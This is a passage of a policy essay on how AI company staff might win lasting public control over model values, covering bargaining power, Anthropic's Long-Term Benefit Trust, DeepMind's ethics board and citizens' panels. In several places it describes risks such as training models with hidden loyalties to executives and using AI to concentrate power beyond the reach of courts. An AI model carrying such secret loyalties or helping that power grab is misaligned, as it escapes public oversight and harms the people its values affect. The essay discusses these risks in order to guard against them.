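Korbak and colleagues wrote that people who work on safety "see risks before anyone else", which is almost true by definition for a model that the company has not released. But this knowledge mainly justifies disclosing the risks rather than deciding how to respond to them, just as a radiologist who finds a tumour has to tell the patient but does not get to choose the treatment.

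Staff are also complicit in wrongs they help their company commit. The Dragonfly protesters warned that giving the Chinese government access to user data would make Google "complicit in oppression and human rights abuses" (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre). People who would share the blame for a wrong are entitled to refuse to take part, even if the public approves of it. This argument supports refusal, but it can't show that staff should decide what the company does instead.

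Staff who demand a procedure need a third argument, that no one else can act in time. Congress has passed no law protecting AI whistleblowers, let alone one that gives the public a say over a model's values, and staff may lose their leverage before Congress acts. Roman law had a doctrine for a similar situation, *negotiorum gestio*, which survives in the civil codes of France and Germany. If a storm damages an absent neighbour's roof, someone may repair it without permission, but may not redesign the house. They must do the repair as the neighbour would want and hand control back when the neighbour returns. For AI staff, that would mean keeping the question of values open until the public can answer it.

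The argument from urgency is dangerous because anyone can use it. In April 2026, Karp and a co-author used it to support the opposite conclusion, urging American companies to build AI weapons because the country's adversaries "will not pause to indulge in theatrical debates" (Fortune (2026)). A chief executive who wanted to set a model's values without consulting anyone could also say there was no time.

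Critics argue that staff would probably entrench their own views. Google staff campaigned in 2019 against a conservative member of the company's ethics council, and staff at AI companies could easily accept a representative panel in principle, then find reasons to reject its members or conclusions. The surveys also show that staff views are unlikely to be representative of the public's.

The other danger is that staff side with a leader, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023, when a large share sale was at stake. A chief executive with the staff's support can claim that a decision reflects more than private ambition, and outsiders may find it hard to tell an independent workforce from one that is afraid or well paid. Staff would then do more harm than if they had no voice, because their approval could be mistaken for a public mandate. I think this is the more serious of the two objections, since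 staff who only pressed their own opinions would still be a check on the person in charge.

### Trustees who leave the question open

Defenders can reply that staff would act as trustees, who use their own judgement about what is good for the people they represent, rather than as delegates, who follow those people's expressed wishes. Edmund Burke gave the classic defence of trustees in 1774, when he told the voters of Bristol that a representative owed them judgement as well as hard work. Those voters could still reject him, and six years later he withdrew from the contest there when he saw that he would lose. AI staff would have similar discretion, but no voters could remove them. Defenders can answer that staff would use very little of that discretion, because they would force the company to put the question to the public rather than answer it themselves.

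*Fragments of equality in representative politics* (Saward 2016) gives this some support. Where people cannot freely accept or reject a claim to speak for them, its second-best test favours those who are trying to create the conditions in which they could. One of its examples is Aung San Suu Kyi's campaign against military rule in Myanmar. In 2019, she went to the International Court of Justice to defend Myanmar against the charge of genocide. The test gives people credit for openness before they have the power to provide it, so it would be wise to withdraw that credit from staff who win a public process and then try to manage it.

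The weak point is that whoever designs the procedure shapes the result. In a hypothetical case, a panel of 300 people must decide whether a model may help armies choose targets, and 70% of Americans and 40% of everyone else would say yes. If the company draws members in proportion to its revenue from each country, and half of that revenue is American, about 165 vote yes and the proposal passes. If it draws them in proportion to world population, about 124 vote yes and the proposal fails, even though nobody has changed their mind or cheated.

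The size of the majority matters just as much. In 2004 the Canadian province of British Columbia asked 160 citizens, most of them chosen by lot, to recommend a voting system. After working for most of a year, they proposed a new one. The provincial government had already ruled that the change would need 60% of the vote in a referendum. It got 57.7%, so the old system stayed.

People may also reject a fair design because of who set it up. Saward cites a study of national bodies meant to represent Aboriginal Australians. They failed partly because the government had created and funded them, and partly because they had too little connection to Aboriginal communities. A citizens' panel funded by an AI company and designed by its employees would invite the same suspicion. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* adds that a very thorough set of rules can do harm by seeming to settle questions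 that the public should still be debating. Staff therefore have a reason to ask for a short list of rules.

The best answer for staff is to design as little as possible. They could insist that the company obey the outcome and not pick the panel's members, leave the rest to people with no shares in the company, and let the first panel rewrite the rules for the second. Someone would still have to choose who writes the first rules. If AI takes over the research in 2027 or 2028, the staff themselves, or an organisation they already knew and trusted, would probably have to do it.

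## Which safeguards could outlast the staff who win them

A citizens' panel would remain a safeguard only if the company kept obeying it after replacing the staff who demanded it, no matter who wrote the panel's first rules. An executive could sincerely promise this in 2026 and find in 2028 that keeping the promise was expensive and that nobody could enforce it. Economists have studied the same commitment problem in the history of voting rights.

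### Why rulers gave up power

Ruling elites in the nineteenth century could have bought off angry workers with money, but in most Western countries they eventually extended the vote. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) explains this as a way to prevent revolution. A bad harvest or a lost war might let poor people organise for a while, but once the danger passed, an elite that still made the laws could stop paying: "current transfers do not ensure future transfers". Voting rights solved this problem by changing who would make the laws later.

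Suppose workers will revolt unless they expect to receive at least 50 over ten years, and the elite can pay them at most 20 a year. The elite pays only when workers can revolt. If they can revolt this year and have a one-in-ten chance of being able to in each later year, they can expect 20 now and 18 over the other nine years. The total of 38 is too little to prevent a revolt, so the elite has to offer the vote. If the chance is one in two, they can expect 110, and the elite can keep its monopoly on power.

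A group that can often threaten its rulers can rely more on their promises than a group with one brief opportunity. AI researchers are closer to the second group. If AI permanently takes over their work, their chance of being able to threaten the company again falls towards zero, and they can count on little beyond what they get immediately.

*Dictatorship, Democratization, and Trade Policy* argues that the rulers of nineteenth-century Britain and Prussia held off democracy with temporary concessions on trade, which worked where they faced no commitment problem. An AI company can similarly offer its researchers more pay and shares. Staff who want money can accept such an offer because it is worth having even if the company never pays them another bonus. Those who want the public to have a say need an institution.

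Controllers also face a commitment problem. Executives may refuse to share power because they expect staff to return a month later with a larger demand. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), explaining the economics prize that Acemoglu and Robinson shared with Simon Johnson, gave the commitment problem as a reason why harmful institutions persist. Staff could reduce executives' fear of further demands by promising not to strike over the same subject for a fixed period.

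The comparison with winning the vote fails after the safeguards are granted. In Acemoglu and Robinson's *A Theory of Political Transitions*, the poor threaten revolution mainly during crises, but crises can return. British workers who gained the vote in 1867 could still strike, riot or refuse to fight, so a government that tried to take the vote away would have risked the unrest it had feared before. Researchers whom AI has replaced may have no work left to withhold. They would also have won a right for strangers, whereas the new voters were defending their own.

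People outside the company may keep some power that the staff will lose. Voters can elect an attorney general who takes a company to court, customers can leave, and governments can refuse permits or contracts. A durable safeguard has to rely on people like these to enforce it, since their power does not come from doing AI research.

### How large a penalty would have to be

In the bargaining model's third case, 90% of researchers threaten to leave a company where AI can do 95% of their work, and the threat is worth $1.35 billion. Suppose that the company promised a binding public process years earlier, when the same threat was worth $9 billion, and that keeping the promise now costs it $3 billion. Its controllers gain $1.65 billion by breaking the promise, unless someone else can penalize them for it.

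Let *K* be the cost of keeping the promise and *L* what is left of the staff's threat. Let *F* be what controllers lose if an outsider enforces the promise, and *e* the chance, as they see it, that this happens. They keep the promise if

e × F > K − L

With these numbers, the expected penalty, e × F, has to exceed $1.65 billion. If controllers think the chance of enforcement is 50%, the loss F must exceed $3.3 billion, and if they think it is 25%, F must exceed $6.6 billion. Once AI can do all the researchers' work, *L* is zero and the expected penalty has to exceed $3 billion. It would have to be higher if more powerful AI raised the cost of sharing control.

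Few existing fines are that large. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz. At that rate, the EU AI Act's maximum fine for providers of general-purpose models, 3% of annual worldwide turnover, would be about $2 billion. Controllers would have to think it more than 80% likely for it to be enough, and the Act does not require a public process anyway. California is seeking $2,500 per violation from OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. To reach the same total at that rate, a court would have to find 660,000 violations. A court order is potentially much stronger than a fine, because executives who defy one can go to prison for contempt.

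How an arrangement would do on this test depends on who can enforce it, who can change it, and whether it works without staff.

### DeepMind's ethics board

The ethics board that Google promised DeepMind's founders in 2014 does badly on all three. It rested on a private contract, and the people best placed to enforce it were the founders, who had become Google employees and would have had to sue their own employer. Google and the founders could renegotiate without asking anyone else, and they spent years doing so. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended those talks without granting DeepMind independence, and that a council made up mostly of Google executives would oversee the ethics of its work.

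Google also never published a list of the board's members. DeepMind's researchers were very hard to replace in those years and might have put pressure on Google over a board that had stopped meeting, but employees can't easily organise around terms that only a few people have read.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is much more durable because its power comes from the company's charter. It holds a special class of stock (Class T) that has no financial value but lets it elect directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) described how the Trust would elect more of the board over time. The Trust now elects four of the seven directors.

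The trustees choose their own successors by majority vote and serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit, according to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*. Neil Shah, a global health expert, chairs the Trust. The other trustees are Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve; Richard Fontaine, a national security expert; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who joined in October. The fifth seat was empty when Anthropic filed its final prospectus. Anthropic's founders helped pick the first trustees, and the law scholar Kevin Frazier called the reliance on five people "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", as quoted by Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*.

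Press accounts differ on how much power the trustees have. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a Wall Street Journal article in German, reported that they can stop company decisions. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) noted that Anthropic's share filing gives them no authority over daily management or strategy. Both accounts can be true if the trustees act by replacing directors. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by the pseudonymous loops, reported that the trustees also get advance notice of certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. But Frazier saw nothing in the prospectus that clearly required executives to let the board decide whether to release a dangerous model.

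Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expected Anthropic's share sale to put more pressure on this structure. When the shares began trading in November, the Trust kept its four board seats. The seven co-founders gained 50.1% of the general vote, which elects the other three directors. Selling more ordinary shares won't dilute that share of the vote. If a majority of the founders cannot agree, their votes follow those of ordinary shareholders.

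The listing also gave employees a possible say over one designated seat among the Trust's four. The board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the Trust's choice for that seat, or its removal of that director without cause, and put the decision to an employee vote, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026). KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, sits on that committee. If the other six directors split evenly between the founders' choices and the Trust's, the designated director would decide the matter, and employees might have decided who held that seat.

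This gives Anthropic's staff formal influence over the board, which the organisers of Google's 2018 walkout asked for and never got. But it is poorly suited to outlasting them. If AI takes over most of the work, the voters could shrink from more than 5,000 people to a few hundred whom managers chose to keep, so the company's leaders would control who votes even though the vote formally remained.

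Stokel-Walker reports that changing the structure would need substantial agreement from several parties. Before the listing, loops found that converting the Trust's stock into ordinary shares required the Trust's consent and large majorities of several classes of shareholder. But neither the trust agreement nor a related voting agreement was public then. In 2023 Anthropic had described a failsafe that would let a large enough majority of stockholders change the Trust without the trustees' consent. In early October, someone reading the charter could not tell whether this failsafe still existed or how large the majority had to be.

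Enforcement is the Trust's weakest point. Anthropic's directors have a duty to its public mission as well as to profit, but under Delaware law only shareholders can sue to enforce that duty. While Anthropic was private, they needed 2% of the company, a stake worth about $30 billion at the valuation expected in October. Now that it is listed, they need only $2 million of shares, so a pension fund or a few former employees could bring a case. They would probably struggle to win, because judges defer to directors who are informed and have no personal interest in a decision. Nor could any shareholder use the duty to demand a citizens' panel that the charter does not mention.

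Suppliers may also put more pressure on the trustees as staff lose their ability to do so. Seven technology companies, including Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, bought $26 billion of Anthropic's shares alongside the public offering. Those shares carry no vote on general matters, but some suppliers have contracts that govern when Anthropic can draw on financing and what happens if it misses a payment. Zinner found no evidence that any of them had used these contracts to pressure the company. Automating research would remove the researchers' leverage but not the suppliers', because it would require even more chips.

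### Published rules for models

Anthropic and OpenAI also publish the principles they use to train their models. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, released in January 2026, includes an instruction not to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. OpenAI keeps earlier versions of its equivalent, the Model Spec, online, so anyone can see what it has changed.

Each company can rewrite its document whenever it likes. A regulator might punish a company for misdescribing its product to customers, but the people affected by Claude's values cannot sue Anthropic for changing them.

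Such rules could still work without staff if the training succeeds. A model that refuses to build a hidden loyalty into its successor will refuse even when no engineer is watching, which matters most when AI does the research. But the people who control the company could train a different model that would build the loyalty in. Anthropic's constitution covers its general-access models and allows for specialised models that do not fully fit it, which might include a model used only for research inside the company.

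| Arrangement | Who can enforce it | Who can change it | Does it work without staff? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's ethics board | In practice only the founders, who worked for Google | Google and the founders | It hardly worked with them |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Trustees, through directors; shareholders, in court | Several parties together | Mostly, but one seat can depend on an employee vote |
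| Published model rules | Nobody directly | The company alone | Partly, until the company trains another model |
| OpenAI's agreement with California | The attorney general, in court | OpenAI, with the attorney general's consent | Yes, if the attorney general learns of breaches |

OpenAI's agreement with California is the strongest of the four arrangements because a public official can enforce it. The similar terms with Delaware already seem to have had some effect, because in September 2026 OpenAI's nonprofit appointed Paul Christiano as its second director who observes the commercial board without a vote. Still, the tax law scholar Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that outsiders find it hard to judge how well these companies are governed because the companies have to publish so little. None of the four arrangements lets the public decide anything about a model's values.

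### What public input has looked like

The best-known attempt to let outsiders write a model's values is Collective Constitutional AI, which Anthropic ran in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit. They recruited about 1,000 American adults, roughly representative in age, gender, income and region, and asked them what rules an AI system should follow. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and can add their own.

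Polis sorted the participants into two groups with different patterns of opinion. The researchers kept statements with broad support in both groups, merged similar ones and rewrote them as instructions for training. About half of the resulting ideas matched those in Anthropic's own constitution at the time. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and accessibility for disabled people.

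Anthropic then trained one small model on the public's constitution and another on its own. The two did about equally well on mathematics and language tasks, and people found them similarly helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's version showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories. So the method worked technically, and public control need not make a model worse. The experiment could not show whether a company would follow the public when doing so cost it money, because none of the principles seems to have been expensive to follow.

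None of this bound Anthropic. Its staff chose the opening statements, removed some that participants had submitted and decided how much agreement was enough. The model was experimental and was not a product. In 2024 Anthropic added one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution it used for Claude 3. It later replaced that list of principles with the longer constitution of January 2026, which its staff wrote after consulting outside experts but without a comparable public vote.

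In 2023, OpenAI gave $100,000 to each of ten teams, chosen from almost 1,000 applicants, to design and test democratic ways of setting rules for AI. In 2025, it asked more than 1,000 people from around the world to rank possible answers to sensitive questions and explain their choices. OpenAI compared their rankings with those its Model Spec implied, and its researchers drafted possible changes where the two differed.

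OpenAI adopted some of those changes, put off others and rejected a few. For example, it kept its default against producing political content tailored to particular people, even though many participants were willing to allow it. OpenAI may well have been right, since such content could help someone manipulate voters on a large scale. But a company with the power to overrule the public could also use it for bad reasons.

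Facebook once came closer to binding itself. In 2009 it began letting users vote on changes to its site rules and promised to obey the result if 30% of active users took part, a turnout they were never likely to reach. In 2012 it proposed abolishing these votes. About 668,000 people voted on the proposal and some 88% opposed it, but the threshold was around 300 million, so Facebook went ahead.

### A demand staff could make now

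Staff who wanted something sturdier could ask a company to sign an agreement with five parts before they gave up their threat to leave.

1. The agreement would name the procedure. An outside body would draw a panel by lot, and the company would have to train its models, including those it uses only internally, on the panel's answers to a short list of questions. One question might be whether a model may ever obey secret instructions from the company's own executives.
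2. It would set a trigger that comes before full automation. The panel might have to meet once AI agents finish 75% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff delegate to them, or by 30 June 2027, whichever came first.
3. An outsider would enforce it. A state attorney general and a few named civil-society groups would have the right to go to court, and the company would lodge a large deposit with an independent trustee, who would keep the money if a court found a breach.
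4. The company would publish the agreement, the panel's decisions and an outside auditor's report on whether its models follow them.
5. Nobody could amend it quietly. Any change would need 90 days' public notice and the consent of both the panel and the attorney general, and secret side agreements would be void.

A fixed date is needed because companies can influence measurements. OpenAI's agents had a rate of 46% this autumn, and the company could keep it below 75% by giving them harder work. Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research also left room for dispute over whether progress had crossed it. The panel would have to meet well before AI could do 89% of the researchers' work, because at that point the 90% walkout in the earlier model would no longer be a sufficient threat.

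To deter controllers from breaking the commitment, the deposit would need to be more than $3.3 billion if they thought they had an even chance of losing it. Anthropic could afford this because, according to Zinner, it expects to keep about $117 billion from the public offering and the private sale. A company that intended to keep its word would lose little, since the trustee could invest the money and eventually return it with the earnings. Staff could therefore learn something about the company's intentions from an outright refusal, although executives might also refuse because they feared that a court would misjudge them.

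The auditor matters because a penalty works only if someone notices the breach, and after automation there may be no engineers left to notice it. The auditor would therefore need direct access to training records and a budget that the company could not cut. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's share filing to mean that the company accepts embedded outside evaluators, so the auditor may be the easiest part to win.

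No staff campaign seems to have asked for all of this. The ethics oversight body that the DeepMind union's organisers want could become something similar, depending on its terms. The safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed asked for lasting access for independent evaluators, which resembles the fourth part. In 2018, signatories of the Dragonfly letter wanted a permanent ethics review, but with seats for employees. The signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" wanted governments to control the speed of AI development but said nothing about its values.

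### Objections

Rules that staff write in 2026 could lock in mistakes for a long time. In 1787 the smaller US states had unusual leverage because the others wanted them in the union. They used it to get two senators for every state, and a clause in the Constitution that no state can lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent. The arrangement has outlasted their leverage by more than two centuries, as staff would want their own safeguards to do, but it also gives Wyoming as many senators as California, which has more than 60 times as many people.

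Staff could limit this danger by letting each panel's answers expire after two years while the duty to hold a panel continued. The company could lobby again at each renewal, but a bad rule would have an end date. It seems better to make only the procedure hard to change, because nobody yet knows what questions the AI systems of 2030 will raise.

Rivals may also refuse to sign. A company that obeyed a panel could lose customers to one that did not, and its staff might hurt their employer without changing what the industry builds. Mowshowitz finds the same reasoning in Anthropic's filing, which describes pacing as something the whole industry would have to do together. An agreement could release the company if a competitor pulled ahead, but executives would have a strong incentive to claim that one had. It would be safer to begin with questions on which obeying the panel would do little harm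 to the company's business. For example, few customers would leave because a panel had forbidden secret loyalties to the chief executive, and the ban might attract others.

A harder problem is that controllers might become strong enough to ignore courts. Judges depend on officials to carry out their orders. If those officials wanted the AI system the company was building, or if the company could defy them, the chance of enforcement might fall to one in a hundred. The penalty would then have to exceed $165 billion. The deposit would work better than a fine because the trustee would already hold the money, but losing a few billion dollars would hardly deter someone about to gain control of a government. The agreement could help only before that point, by letting a panel, an auditor or a court expose the attempt while the company still depended on banks, customers and electricity suppliers that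 could refuse to deal with it.
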